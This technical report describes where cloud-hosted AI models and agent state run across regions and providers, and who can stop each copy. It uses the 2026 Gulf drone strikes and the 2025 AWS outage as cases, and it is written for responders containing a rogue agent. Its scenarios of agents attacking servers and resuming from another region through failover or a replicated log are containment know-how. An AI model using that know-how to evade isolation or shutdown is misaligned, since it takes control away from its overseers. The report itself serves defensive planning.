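Azure customers first choose a region and create a resource there, which gives them an address for their requests. According to Microsoft's *Business Continuity and Disaster Recovery (BCDR) considerations with Azure OpenAI*, the resource and its operations belong to that region from then on. The customer then adds a model and picks a deployment type. A regional deployment runs the model in the resource's own region. A data-zone deployment may run it anywhere within one zone, either the US or the EU. A global deployment may run it in any Azure region that has the model.

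Microsoft reserves the right to expand the zones without notice. In May 2026 the EU zone had regions in nine countries, including Norway and Switzerland, which aren't EU members.

A "global" Azure deployment still depends heavily on one region. Microsoft warns that an interruption in the primary region affects all traffic that first goes to that region, for both global standard and data-zone standard deployments. The deployment type determines where Azure may compute the answer, but Azure can forward a request only after it reaches the customer's endpoint in the primary region.

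Microsoft therefore advises customers to create a second resource in another region, with the same models. Both resources draw on the same pool of accelerators across the zone, so the second adds no computing power and protects only against losing the first address. Foundry doesn't switch between the two automatically. The customer needs a gateway, a program in front of both addresses that stops sending requests to one that fails. If a region were isolated, a company with a gateway outside it might lose a few seconds of work, while a company whose only address was in that region would be offline until somebody set up another, even if Azure had free accelerators elsewhere.

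Azure customers can block a deployment type. The rule Microsoft provides matches the type's code, such as `GlobalStandard`, so a company that wants no global processing has to block the global reserved-capacity and batch types too. Microsoft is also previewing "instant" access, which lets customers call some models without creating a deployment and may process those calls in any Azure region. A rule that checks deployments would probably not block these calls.

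### Google's endpoints for Claude and Gemini

Google sells its own Gemini models and Anthropic's Claude through the same platform, again with a choice of addresses, called endpoints. A global endpoint sends each request to any region with free capacity. According to *The global endpoint offers improved availability for Anthropic’s Claude on Vertex AI* (Yao and Pareek, 2025), when Google has cached a long prompt, it sends repeat requests to the region that holds the cache, or to the next available region if the first is full. A multi-region endpoint keeps processing inside the United States or the European Union.

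A request sent to a regional endpoint may be processed outside that region. Yao and Pareek described regional endpoints in 2025 as keeping processing within the chosen region, but in its later documentation Google Cloud promises only that a request to the Iowa address stays within the United States. Customers' use of the Iowa address therefore doesn't show that a model runs in Iowa. Some models do run inside a single country in Europe, such as France or Germany.

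Google also charges 10% more for regional and multi-region endpoints than for global ones for recent Claude models, according to Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud*. Regional endpoints serve only Claude Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models, according to Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)*, so customers who want newer models have to let Google choose among regions.

Google differs from the other two providers in how requests enter. Its global address contains no region, and Google Cloud ends the customer's encrypted connection as close to the customer as it can, so customers don't depend on an entry region they chose. If one region went offline, nearby customers would probably connect through another location without changing anything. The table lists the options at all three providers.

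| Service and option | Where a request enters | Where the model may run |
|---|---|---|
| Bedrock, one region | Region the customer calls | The same region |
| Bedrock, geographic profile | Region the customer calls | A fixed list of regions in one area |
| Bedrock, global profile | Region the customer calls | Any commercial AWS region |
| Foundry, regional | Region of the customer's resource | The same region |
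| Foundry, data zone | Region of the customer's resource | Any region in the US or EU zone |
| Foundry, global | Region of the customer's resource | Any Azure region with the model |
| Google, regional endpoint | Address of a named region | The surrounding country or wider area |
| Google, multi-region endpoint | Address for the US or the EU | Any region in that area with the model |
| Google, global endpoint | Location near the customer | Any region with the model |

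### Models that customers have fine-tuned

Fine-tuning, further training on a customer's own examples, produces new weights that don't spread across regions the way a provider's standard models do. On Bedrock, a customized model exists only in the region and account where the customer made it until the customer copies it, according to AWS's *Copy a customized or shared model to use in a Region* (2026). A recipient of a model shared from another account also has to copy it to a region before using it. Isolating one region may therefore cut off every runnable copy of a fine-tuned model, but is very unlikely to do so for the standard model it came from.

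A model's weights don't always run where they are stored. Google Cloud keeps a customer's custom weights in the location the customer chose, but the endpoint the customer uses determines where processing happens. Azure has a cheap deployment type for testing fine-tuned models, which deletes each deployment after 24 hours. Until then, the model may run in any Azure region, so one that its owner thinks of as being in Sweden could be running in Texas.

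### What each kind of cut stops

Suppose a provider runs a model in ten regions of equal size, all 80% busy, and someone isolates one of them. The provider loses a tenth of its capacity. If that region only processed requests, the other nine take over its work and run at about 89%. Customers whose requests it was processing have to send them again, and some answers may come more slowly, but the provider may not lose any customers.

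Now suppose that 30% of requests entered through the isolated region, from customers with no second address. Those customers lose the service completely. The other nine regions handle the remaining 70% of requests and are only about 62% busy, so the model has more spare capacity than before the cut. The cut looks severe when measured by customers, but it leaves nine-tenths of the runnable copies untouched.

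Isolating a processing region also requires cutting its connection to the provider's own network. If a government ordered only internet carriers to disconnect northern Virginia, the region could still process requests that enter the provider's network in Ohio or Ireland.

Customers can also send their requests to a different region. More than 20 AWS regions accept global requests, and switching the entry region means changing one setting in the code. This might take anywhere from a minute for an attacker with stolen credentials to a day for a company with a slow approval process. The account's permissions and usage limits have to cover the new region, and on Azure the customer needs a resource there.

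### An agent's state is separate from the model

Cutting off a model's users is different from stopping a particular agent, because most of what distinguishes one agent from another is outside the model. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how the company divides the agents it runs for customers into separate parts. A session log records everything that has happened. A program called a harness calls the model and passes the model's instructions to tools. The model can run code and edit files in a closed-off environment called a sandbox. Credentials for outside services are kept in a vault that the sandbox can't reach, and a separate program fetches them when the agent needs them.

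Each part can fail and restart without the others. If the harness crashes, Anthropic's system starts a new one, which reads the log and continues from the last event. This makes the service reliable, but it also means that destroying the machine where an agent is working may not end its task if the log survives.

While it answers, the model also keeps a working memory called the KV cache, which holds intermediate results for the text so far. Each region has its own caches, and a router in one region can't detect those in another, according to Ling and colleagues. If a cache is lost, any copy of the model can rebuild it from the text of the conversation. This takes about 0.1 milliseconds per token in their examples, so even 100,000 tokens (several hundred pages) take only about 10 seconds. Ling and colleagues propose a system for finding and using caches across regions, which would save that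 time and send more requests from one region to another.

The log, files and credentials are harder to replace, so responders need to know where they are and whether they are replicated. In its standard form, Microsoft's agent service keeps conversations in a database, files in a storage account and indexed documents in a search service, all owned by the customer. Microsoft tells customers to replicate the database to a second region. Azure automatically copies its key vaults, which hold passwords and keys, to a second region.

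Even so, an agent in this service can't simply move to another region. If a whole region fails, Microsoft tells customers to rebuild their agents in another one, which takes 30 minutes or more per project. The rebuilt agents have new identifiers and can't access earlier conversations, because the service stores its records under the old project's identifier. When the first region returns, the original agents resume with the state they had before. An isolated agent is paused, and it would continue if the region were reconnected without deleting the agent first.

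These limits come from how Microsoft's service attaches records to projects. A database replica may still contain the conversation's text, and developers who wrote their own agent program could have the program read the text from that replica.

### One agent in three regions

Suppose an agent is attacking other companies' servers. Its program and tools run in region B. The program calls Bedrock's global profile in B, and Bedrock happens to run the model in region A. The agent's log, files and credentials are in region C.

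Cutting off region A interrupts one answer. The program sends the request again, Bedrock picks another region, and the copy there rebuilds the working memory in a few seconds, so the attack continues almost without a pause. If the developer had fixed the model to region A, the agent would stop until a person or program changed the setting.

Isolating region B stops the attack traffic, because the agent's tools are there. The agent's program may keep running inside B, and it might get answers if B has a copy of the model, but it can't reach its victims or its records. Someone outside B could start a new program that reads the log in C and calls the model through another entry region. Restarting from the log is routine in a system like Anthropic's, but whether the restart would happen in a different region depends on how the operator set it up. When B reconnects, the old program may resume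 alongside the new one, which would leave two agents with the same task and credentials.

**Cutting C** leaves the model and the program running but without access to the records. A program that must save each event before it continues stops at the next step. In Microsoft's service, losing the database stops every agent that depends on it. A program that holds recent history in memory could continue for a while, using credentials it has already fetched until they expire. If the database replicates to another region, D, the agent may resume there. Microsoft estimates that switching to the second region takes 30 minutes or more once it begins, and that up to 15 minutes of recent records may be lost.

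Cutting off A does the least, although the model is running there. Responders can learn that A is involved from the `inferenceRegion` field in Bedrock's log, but Bedrock writes that log in B, and the settings that point to C are probably also in B. Responders should save the log and the settings before they cut off B, or they may not know where to look for the agent's records when a second copy appears.

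## Counting the copies held by other clouds, customers and the public

One provider's logs can show where an agent's model ran on its machines, but they don't cover copies of the same weights elsewhere. The developer runs some of those copies on rented computers. Cloud providers, customers and members of the public hold others, and the developer may have no way to switch them off. An inventory of runnable copies therefore has to record where each one is and who can stop it.

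### The developer's own fleet on rented machines

Anthropic has published more than most developers about where its model, Claude, runs. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) said that it trains and runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, and that this mix makes the service more resilient. When it extended its agreement with Amazon, it said it was using over a million Trainium2 chips that month. That is more than twice as many as Project Rainier had when it opened.

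Other companies also host Claude. *What We Know About Anthropic's Infrastructure Commitments So Far* (Converge Digest, June 2026) lists six: AWS, Google, Microsoft, CoreWeave, Fluidstack and SpaceX's AI subsidiary. Anthropic has since reportedly agreed to rent a campus that the British company Nscale plans to build in West Virginia (Hsiao, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly commits US$45 billion to Nscale for AI computing capacity*). Anthropic also plans its own data centers, which partners will build and manage. A contract shows only where copies may run later. Nscale's campus is still a plan, and Fluidstack was due to break ground on its sites during 2026.

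Anthropic's software treats these machines as a pool. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company's share prospectus, made public in October 2026, describes an "orchestration layer" that assigns work to different chips across the different clouds. The chips include AMD's GPUs as well as the three types Anthropic named in April. Anthropic built the software to cut costs and to depend less on any one supplier. In an emergency, the software could help the company find and stop copies of its models, but it could also move a lost site's work to another cloud.

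The owner of a rented site can also shut it down. Anthropic rents all the capacity of Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis with over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. Its owner is a subsidiary of SpaceX, whose Grok chatbot competes with Claude, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026). If one copy of a large model takes 16 GPUs, a site of that size has room for more than 13,000 copies. An order to stop everything in the building could go to SpaceX, which could cut the power or the network. But a site's owner doesn't necessarily know which model runs on which machine, so an order to stop one version of Claude would have to go to Anthropic.

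Only some of the running copies serve customers. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, with less than a third going to serving customers and most going to research and development. Much of the research spending goes to training, but researchers also run finished and unreleased models. Those copies don't appear on any cloud's list of regions where customers can buy the model.

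OpenAI also uses several providers. Besides Microsoft, AWS, Oracle and CoreWeave, it has used Google Cloud since 2025. In February 2026 it began running a small coding model on machines from Cerebras, which makes very large AI chips.

### What "identical" means on different chips

The weights are the same on every chip, but the program that uses them differs. A compiler translates the model's calculations into instructions for one type of chip, and engineers decide how precisely to store each number and how to divide the model among the chips. The resulting programs round numbers slightly differently, so two copies can give slightly different probabilities for the next token.

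Anthropic tries to keep these differences too small for users to notice. It holds its versions for Trainium, Nvidia and Google chips to "strict equivalence standards", according to its *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). The postmortem describes how the versions stopped being equivalent in August and September 2025.

Two of the three faults affected only TPU servers. On August 25, engineers deployed a faulty setting that sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so some users who asked questions in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the answer. The other TPU fault came from the compiler. Claude computed probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler converted some steps to 32 bits to save time. Parts of the program then identified different tokens as the most likely, and the most likely token was sometimes dropped from the choices. Engineers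 had worked around this problem in December 2024. When they removed the workaround in August 2025, they exposed a second error in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens, which gave completely wrong results, but only for certain models and batch sizes.

Neither TPU fault affected Claude on Amazon Bedrock or Google's platform. The third fault, which sent some requests to the wrong group of servers, affected both. In its worst hour, it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's own service. The share peaked at 0.18% on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's platform.

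Responders need to know whether harmful behavior comes from the weights or from the software around them. A dangerous tendency learned in training is present in every copy, but if the cause is a fault in the software for one type of chip, withdrawing the copies on that chip may be enough, and the rest of the service can continue. But finding the cause can take longer than responders have in an emergency. Anthropic's users began complaining in early August, the company opened its investigation in late August, and the overlapping faults produced different symptoms on different platforms.

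### Copies that a cloud provider runs under license

Anthropic says more than 100,000 customers run Claude through Bedrock, but it doesn't control the servers that answer them. According to AWS's documentation, AWS keeps a "model deployment account" in every Bedrock region for each company whose models it sells. AWS owns and runs these accounts, copies the company's software into them and serves the model from there. The company has no access to the accounts, so it can't see customers' prompts and answers.

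The developer also can't switch the model off itself. If Claude runs on Bedrock in ten regions, it runs from ten accounts that Anthropic can't enter, so Anthropic has to ask AWS to withdraw it. A customer can stop only its own use. Isolating one region cuts off one of the ten accounts, and AWS can't remove the model from that account remotely until the connection returns.

The 2025 faults give a rough idea of the delay between platforms. Anthropic deployed its correction for the misdirected requests on September 4 and finished the rollout on its own platform and Google's by September 16, and on Bedrock by September 18. This was a gradual repair of a quality problem, and a company withdrawing a dangerous model would presumably move much faster. Even so, a change to the developer's own service doesn't automatically take effect everywhere customers can buy the model.

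A platform's name doesn't always show who runs the copies on it. Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models on its own Azure servers, and according to its documentation, this service doesn't interact with the services OpenAI operates. OpenAI could therefore shut down its whole service without affecting the copies on Azure. But when Microsoft added Claude to Foundry in November 2025, the models ran on Anthropic's infrastructure and Azure handled only access and billing, so Anthropic could stop those copies itself. Amazon's customers can use Claude through Bedrock, and Anthropic said in April 2026 that its own Claude Platform would soon be available through an AWS account too. Responders have to find out who operates each model on each platform, and a new contract can change the operator.

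Commercial interests complicate a request to withdraw a model. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026), which summarizes the prospectus, Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell computing to Anthropic, resell its Claude models and compete with it. A provider that earns money from a model has a reason to ask for evidence before withdrawing it, but one with a competing model has less to lose by agreeing.

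### Copies inside customers' and governments' environments

Some large customers want to run a model in an environment they control, so that their data never reaches its developer. The developer doesn't want them to copy the weights. According to its engineering blog, Slack began running Anthropic's models in 2023 on SageMaker, an AWS service for hosting models, inside an escrow network, which is a sealed section of the cloud between Slack and Anthropic. This kept Slack's data private and prevented Slack from accessing the weights.

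Slack ran copies of the model in several AWS regions to keep its service available. Its engineers decided how many to run, planned the capacity and divided requests among regions. Stopping the model in 2023 would have required Slack to shut down its copies, or AWS to shut down the machines running them. Withdrawing the model from Anthropic's own service would not by itself have stopped Slack's copies.

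The copies could also be older than the ones on public sale. Improvements often reached Bedrock weeks or months before SageMaker, which was one reason Slack began moving to Bedrock in 2024. Slack had added Google Cloud by early 2026 and now relies on copies that cloud providers run. But a customer that stays with a private deployment may still have a version that the developer has replaced everywhere else, so an inventory needs to list versions as well as models.

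Governments go further and buy cloud services that can work without the rest of the cloud. AWS opened its European Sovereign Cloud in Brandenburg, Germany, in January 2026, with its own systems for identity and billing. AWS says this cloud could keep running indefinitely if cut off from the rest of the world. To make this possible, AWS gives authorized staff living in the EU access to a copy of the source code needed to maintain the services. If someone isolated this region, its machines would be much less likely to stop for lack of a distant service than those in an ordinary region.

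Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped is a version of Google's cloud that runs on hardware in a customer's own building, with no connection to Google or the public internet. It has offered Google's Gemini models since August 2025. Cutting the building off from the network would achieve nothing, because it is already isolated. The isolation also protects outsiders, because an agent inside can't attack a company over the internet. To stop Gemini altogether, however, someone would have to go to the building or persuade the people who run it to shut the model down. Google can't send it a command over the network, and an outsider can't easily verify that the operators have complied.

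### Weights that anyone can download

Some developers publish their weights. In January 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.5, a model with about a trillion parameters, on Hugging Face. The compressed files take up about 600 gigabytes, which takes 80 minutes to download at 1 Gbit/s. The license lets people modify and redistribute the model.

After a release like this, cloud companies download the files once and serve the model to their own customers. Enthusiasts convert it to smaller formats for cheaper machines and upload the results under new names. Other sites carry the same files, including ModelScope, a Chinese service similar to Hugging Face. Companies keep internal copies so that their programs don't have to download the model each time they start. Hugging Face displays a download count, but it doesn't show how many copies exist or who has them, because one company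 may account for thousands of downloads and a person who gets the files from a colleague isn't counted.

If Moonshot or Hugging Face took the page down, new users would have to look elsewhere, but everyone who already had the files would keep them. The weights are only numbers, and the developer has no built-in way to disable them. Moonshot can switch off its own service, and each cloud company can switch off the copies it runs. Isolating a region cuts off the copies there, including the popular ones on large clouds, but nobody can say what share of all copies that is.

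### Proving that no copies remain

Some model weights are neither closed nor public, because a developer has shared them with a few partners or a thief has passed them to a small group. Barnett (2026) considers this case in *The Closing Window*, which examines whether governments will still be able to restrain AI development if they later decide that they must. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, argues that authorities might still be able to stop the weights from spreading beyond a limited group, unlike after a public release. Verifying that nobody had already made another copy would be "extremely difficult".

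His reasons apply even to a model that never left its developer. Tamper-proof logs of the many copies made during training would not prove that every copy was accounted for, because an attacker might reconstruct the weights from physical signals from the chips, such as their power use. The developer could do this more easily than an outsider, since it has the machines. The best open models take up only about 1 TB, which fits on a single disk. A government could therefore delete every copy of a dangerous model and still fail to convince a rival government that it had done so.

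Barnett concludes that governments should prevent the training of models that could cause a catastrophe or help build a model that could. If such a model exists anyway, he would monitor the developer's computers to see whether anyone runs it and to catch attempts to take the weights out. He adds that someone may have taken a copy before the monitoring began.

The argument is strongest where a single hidden copy matters, as it does between states that distrust each other. Many emergencies don't require finding every copy. If a company needs to stop an agent from attacking hospitals this afternoon, a forgotten checkpoint on a disk in another country doesn't affect the outcome. A search can also help without proving that no copies remain, since finding nine of ten copies leaves fewer people able to run the model.

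### How far hardware limits who can run a copy

One reply to Barnett is that weights are useless without accelerators, and the largest models need many of them. Holding 1 TB of weights in GPU memory takes at least 13 H100s, which have 80 GB each, so in practice an operator would use two eight-GPU machines. At the on-demand price that Xia and colleagues gave, the pair costs about $197 an hour, or $1.7 million a year. That excludes most individuals, at least from running the model continuously at full speed. A patient user can use less hardware by compressing the weights or keeping part of the model in ordinary memory, which makes the answers much slower.

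Running many agents at once takes a lot of hardware. If one copy handles 40 requests at a time, an operator running 10,000 agents at once would need 250 copies, or 4,000 GPUs. Few organizations have that many, and those that do are easier to find. Barnett himself notes that relatively few large data centers hold the vast majority of the world's AI computing power.

Barnett nevertheless thinks that hardware offers only weak protection. A model that took 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train can run on a few, and he considers it very likely that a catastrophically dangerous model would fit on a cluster too small for the authorities to monitor. He also points to smuggled chips and to rapid growth in the number of AI chips in smaller countries. By the estimates he cites, better methods cut the computing power needed to train a model to a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 a year, so the hardware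 requirements that rule out most people today may not do so for long.

Which side is right depends on what makes the model dangerous. If it can explain how to make a weapon, one copy that answers slowly may be enough, and the cost of two machines will not stop a determined group. A group with two machines can do far less if the danger is that thousands of agents could attack networks or speed up AI research together, and the big cloud providers can stop most of that activity by refusing to run the model. Hardware requirements therefore limit what a hidden copy can do, but they can't be relied on to prevent people from running one.

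### Who can stop which copies

The table sorts the copies by who can stop them. Where it names several parties, any one of them can act alone.

| Copies | Who can stop them, and how | What isolating one region reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own fleet on rented machines | The developer, through its own software; the host, by cutting off the machines | The copies there; those in other regions and on other clouds continue |
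| Copies a cloud provider runs under license | The provider, by withdrawing the model; the developer can only ask | That region's copies; the provider's other regions continue |
| Private deployment in a customer's cloud environment | The customer, by shutting down its copies; the cloud provider, by stopping the machines | All of them if the customer uses one region; otherwise only some |
| Sovereign region built to run when disconnected | Its operator, from inside the region | Outside access to its copies, which can keep running |
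| Air-gapped site | The people who run the building | Nothing, because the site has no outside connection |
| Weights shared with a limited group | Each holder; authorities, if they can find all the holders | Copies in that region, with no proof that others don't exist |
| Public weights | Each holder, for its own copy; clouds and chip owners, by refusing to run the model | Copies in that region; nobody knows how many remain elsewhere |

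## Predicting what moves when a region is lost

An inventory lists the copies of a model as they were before a cut. Within minutes of the cut, programs and people start moving work out of the isolated region, because requests time out and monitoring programs get no reply, just as they would if the region had failed. How much they move depends largely on what customers set up beforehand. Two recent losses at AWS show this in detail, one in March 2026, when drones damaged its data centers in the Gulf, and one in October 2025, when a software fault disrupted its northern Virginia region.

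### How work leaves a region that stops answering

The response to an outage usually runs in this order.

1. Health checks fail. A health check is a small request that a monitoring program sends to a server at regular intervals. A common setting is one check every 30 seconds, with the program treating the server as down after three misses in a row, or about 90 seconds. This needs no human decision, but somebody must have set up the check, and the monitoring program has to run outside the region.
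2. Traffic moves. Between the zones of one region, the provider redirects requests to its own services. Between regions, it does so only for products that span regions, such as Bedrock's global profiles. Other customers need a second site and a gateway in front of both. If the gateway works through DNS, the internet's address directory, the change takes extra minutes, because computers remember old addresses for a while.
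3. Clients retry. Most programs resend failed requests by default. A retry succeeds if the address now leads to a working site. If the address belongs to the lost region, the program keeps failing until someone changes it.
4. The remaining sites add capacity. Automatic scaling starts more machines as load rises, within limits that the customer has set and as long as the provider has machines to spare. For a large language model, this means loading the weights in a region that has a stored copy and free accelerators, which takes a few minutes.
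5. People restore from remote backups. Someone starts new machines in another region, loads the latest copy of the data and sends users to the new address. The data, the program and its passwords must all exist outside the lost region.

A customer who runs in one region and has prepared nothing gets stuck at the third step.

Software inside an isolated region goes through a similar sequence, because its checks on systems outside the region fail. A standby database there may treat the main database as failed and take over its role. If the main database is still working outside, both now accept changes, and somebody has to reconcile the two sets of changes after the region reconnects.

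### The drone strikes of March 2026

After the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, it attacked Israel and several Gulf states with drones and missiles. At about 12:30 UTC on March 1, a strike started a fire in one of the three zones of AWS's region in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and the fire department cut the power. AWS posted updates throughout, and IsDown's *Increased Error Rates* (2026), a page on an outage-tracking site, records them with their times.

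At first the zones worked as AWS designed them to. By 15:09 UTC, AWS had moved most of its own services to the other two zones, where they were recovering. AWS said that customers already running in several zones were unaffected. But by 17:00, demand in the two working zones had risen so much that new machines took longer to start. Customers also couldn't move their public addresses from dead machines to replacements until about 02:00 on March 2.

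Around 06:00 that day, a second zone failed. S3 can survive the loss of one zone, but with two down, many attempts to store or retrieve files failed. Nobody could start a new machine anywhere in the region, although machines already running in the third zone continued. In Bahrain, AWS saw errors rise from 05:56 UTC, according to the networking company Alkira's status log, *Issues with AWS services in the ME-CENTRAL-1 Region* (2026). AWS then confirmed that drones had directly hit two of its facilities in the UAE and that another had damaged a facility in Bahrain by landing nearby.

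AWS's advice changed as the damage spread. On the afternoon of March 1, it suggested that customers use another zone or, if they could, another region. After the second zone failed, about 18 hours after the first strike, it recommended leaving the region. By the afternoon of March 2, it was telling customers to carry out their disaster recovery plans and restore from remote backups, ideally in Europe. On March 3, it urged everyone with workloads in the Middle East to migrate at once.

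The disruption lasted for months. Amazon said on March 24 that drone activity had disrupted Bahrain again, as CRN's *AWS Data Center ‘Disrupted’ By Drones In Middle East* reports, and in April the failure of a second zone took the Bahrain region offline. At the end of April, AWS still listed 37 services in the UAE as disrupted and expected repairs there to take several more months, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). Some UAE workloads still ran normally, according to an AWS update quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*.

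AWS can't recover data that customers kept only in Bahrain or only in the first UAE zone to fail, and it gave up on that data on September 15, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that Bahrain and parts of the UAE region were still out of service in late October, and that AWS planned its next update on Bahrain for early 2027. It also reports that the UAE is considering spreading a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus over several sites. That would protect the campus better against drones and make cutting off any one site less effective.

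### How quickly customers moved

The table gives five documented cases. The times for Careem come from Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* and *Drone strikes hit AWS data centres in UAE*, and those for Policybazaar from Business Recorder. The other three companies reported their own times, Kong in *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026), Grafana in *Complete outage in prod-me-central-1* (2026), and EnterpriseAM, a business news publisher, in a newsletter.

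| Company | What it did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Careem, ride-hailing and delivery | Moved to other AWS regions overnight | Fully working by March 3 |
| Kong, software that manages traffic between programs | Switched its Middle East service to another region | Partial service by 21:35 UTC on March 2 |
| Grafana, monitoring | Told customers to set up an empty account in another region and send new data there | No expected repair time on March 2 |
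| EnterpriseAM, business news | Moved its website and refilled missing data from its own computers | Back online in early March |
| Policybazaar UAE, insurance | Worked with AWS on moving its data abroad, which needed regulators' approval | 60–70% running on March 6 |

Kong had somewhere to move, but the move depended on AWS services that only began to work again at around 19:00 UTC. If those services were in the UAE, as seems likely, completely isolating the region would have blocked the move until the region came back. Grafana's customers could resume monitoring within hours if they acted quickly, but their new accounts started without the old data.

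Some customers could have moved their workloads but were not legally allowed to. Government agencies, banks and healthcare providers in the Gulf often have to keep their data inside the country. Christian (2026), of the telecom research firm TeleGeography, writes in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* that such customers had to endure the outage. An attacker with stolen credentials would ignore such a rule, so a rogue workload might move sooner than a bank's after a region is isolated.

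The security vendor Whisper Security tried to estimate the overall effect. On March 3, two days after the first strike, it scanned 30,910 domain names at addresses that AWS had since stopped announcing to the internet. According to its *AWS Middle East Infrastructure Disruption* (2026), 54% of the domains were operational and 46% were down. It counted 8,301, or about 27%, as having migrated. These are the vendor's own figures, and a website that answers may still have lost its database.

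Most customers in Bahrain left after the first zone there failed and before the region went offline in April, according to an AWS update to customers described in Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026). They had weeks to copy their data out, and AWS gave priority to repairing the tools they needed for it. That period was ending by April 1, when MongoDB, which runs databases for other companies, could no longer modify its customers' databases in Bahrain, according to its *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026).

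A deliberate isolation would cut the path that customers used to leave the Gulf, so the number who eventually left overstates how many would leave a region after a sudden and complete cut. Customers with a current copy elsewhere could still move in minutes or hours, but those without one would have to wait for the network to return.

### Claude in the Gulf

AWS began offering Anthropic's newer Claude models to customers in both Gulf regions five days before the first strike. AWS's *Introducing Amazon Bedrock global cross-Region inference for Anthropic’s Claude models* (2026), dated February 24, covers five models, including Claude Opus 4.6, that customers in the UAE and Bahrain could call through Bedrock's global profile. Bedrock had been available in the UAE since September 2025.

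The post lists the UAE and Bahrain as regions where requests enter, but the models may run in any commercial region, so the list doesn't show whether any accelerators in the Gulf were running Claude. An inventory based on such announcements could include a runnable copy in Bahrain that never existed, and isolating Bahrain to remove it would only have cut off customers.

According to the post, companies will also no longer have to build complex multi-region systems by hand. This was a fair description of how answers were computed, so losing accelerators in the Gulf would have made little difference. But customers' logs and settings stayed in the entry region, and many customers presumably ran their own programs and databases there too, so they still needed a recovery plan for all of these.

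The weak point was the address where requests enter, much as Microsoft warns for its primary regions. The sample program in AWS's post calls Bedrock's address in the UAE, so a customer who copied it depended on that address. AWS didn't mention Bedrock in its public updates of March 1 to 3 or in its list of affected UAE services, which includes SageMaker and the service that manages encryption keys. It is therefore unclear whether calls through the UAE address kept working.

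A customer whose program had survived could regain access to Claude by replacing `me-central-1` in that sample with the name of another region where the account was allowed to use Claude. A program with the right permissions could make the change itself. Claude would have been about as easy to move as any managed service in the Gulf.

According to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, the US military runs an unclassified version of Claude on AWS but hasn't disclosed whether the strikes affected its operations.

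### The northern Virginia outage of October 2025

The damage in the Gulf mostly disrupted companies in the Gulf. Christian writes of global disruption, but the customers he names are banks, payment companies and a ride-hailing platform in the UAE. The Associated Press contrasted this with earlier AWS software failures, which had caused widespread global outages (Chan (2026), in *Iran's revenge*). The clearest recent example of such a failure began in northern Virginia at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on October 19, 2025.

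The fault was in the addresses for DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services use for their own records. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, several copies of an automated program update those addresses in DNS. One copy ran unusually slowly and replaced a new list of addresses with an old one. Another copy then deleted the old list because it was out of date, which left DynamoDB's regional address empty. The automation couldn't repair this, so engineers restored the addresses by hand at 2:25 a.m.

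For those two and a half hours, the outage resembled isolating one service. The database's machines were still there, but nothing could open a new connection to them through the usual address. Customers who had chosen to replicate their tables to other regions could keep using the copies there. Those copies fell behind the ones in Virginia, then caught up by 2:32 a.m., seven minutes after the addresses returned. When an isolation ends, files waiting to be copied out of the region could leave just as quickly.

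Machines already running in Virginia stayed healthy throughout, but starting new ones remained difficult until 1:50 p.m., more than 11 hours after engineers had fixed the database's addresses. The system that manages physical servers has to renew its hold on each one every few minutes, using records kept in DynamoDB. When the database came back, the system tried to renew so many at once that the attempts timed out and went back into the queue. Engineers had to limit new work and restart parts of the system to clear the queue.

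When credentials expired on some working machines in Redshift, AWS's data warehouse, its automation tried to replace the machines. AWS couldn't start the replacements, so customers' warehouses became unavailable, and the last ones returned at 4:05 a.m. on October 21. Automation in an isolated region could likewise take machines out of service gradually as their credentials expire, which makes it hard to predict how long an unattended model would run.

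#### Effects outside Virginia

AWS's other regions had their own copies of most services, yet some functions there failed as well:

- Some customers couldn't sign in to AWS's management console in other regions, including those who used an account's main ("root") login.
- Redshift customers in every region were unable to run queries with AWS user credentials for about an hour and a half, because Redshift looked up users' groups through a service in Virginia. Customers who had created separate users inside their own warehouse had no trouble.
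- AWS's support site moved to another region as planned, then blocked legitimate users because a system that supplied account data returned wrong answers. The site could bypass that system only if it gave no usable answer at all.

The messaging app Signal was also down for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*.

The effect on AI services is less clear. Converge Digest lists SageMaker among more than 75 affected services, but AWS's report doesn't describe any AI service individually. Existing machines kept running, so models already loaded on them probably did too. Customers who wanted to start more copies in Virginia, however, had to wait. Calls to a loaded model could still have failed if the program that received them needed DynamoDB or a new credential.

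Isolating northern Virginia could therefore disrupt customers in regions that the order doesn't mention, without stopping the copies of a model in those regions. The responders might be among those customers. Before an emergency, they should check that they can sign in and issue commands through another region, and ask the provider which shared functions depend on the region they may have to isolate. Isolating the UAE region would probably cause fewer side effects, even if that region held as many copies of the model.

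### Switching off failover before the cut

Customers usually want their work to move to another region as quickly as possible after an accident, but that movement can defeat the purpose of isolating a region deliberately.

Suppose operators isolate northern Virginia at 14:00 to stop a group of agents that are attacking other companies. The agents' developer has set up automatic failover to Oregon, with a replicated log and a second set of credentials. By 14:02, health checks have marked Virginia as down, and Oregon starts the agents' programs. The programs read the log and call the model. If the extra traffic requires more copies of the model, they load within about five minutes. Before 14:10, the attack resumes from Oregon, where nobody may be looking for it. If the operators had not isolated Virginia, the agents would have stayed there, at least until someone or something moved them.

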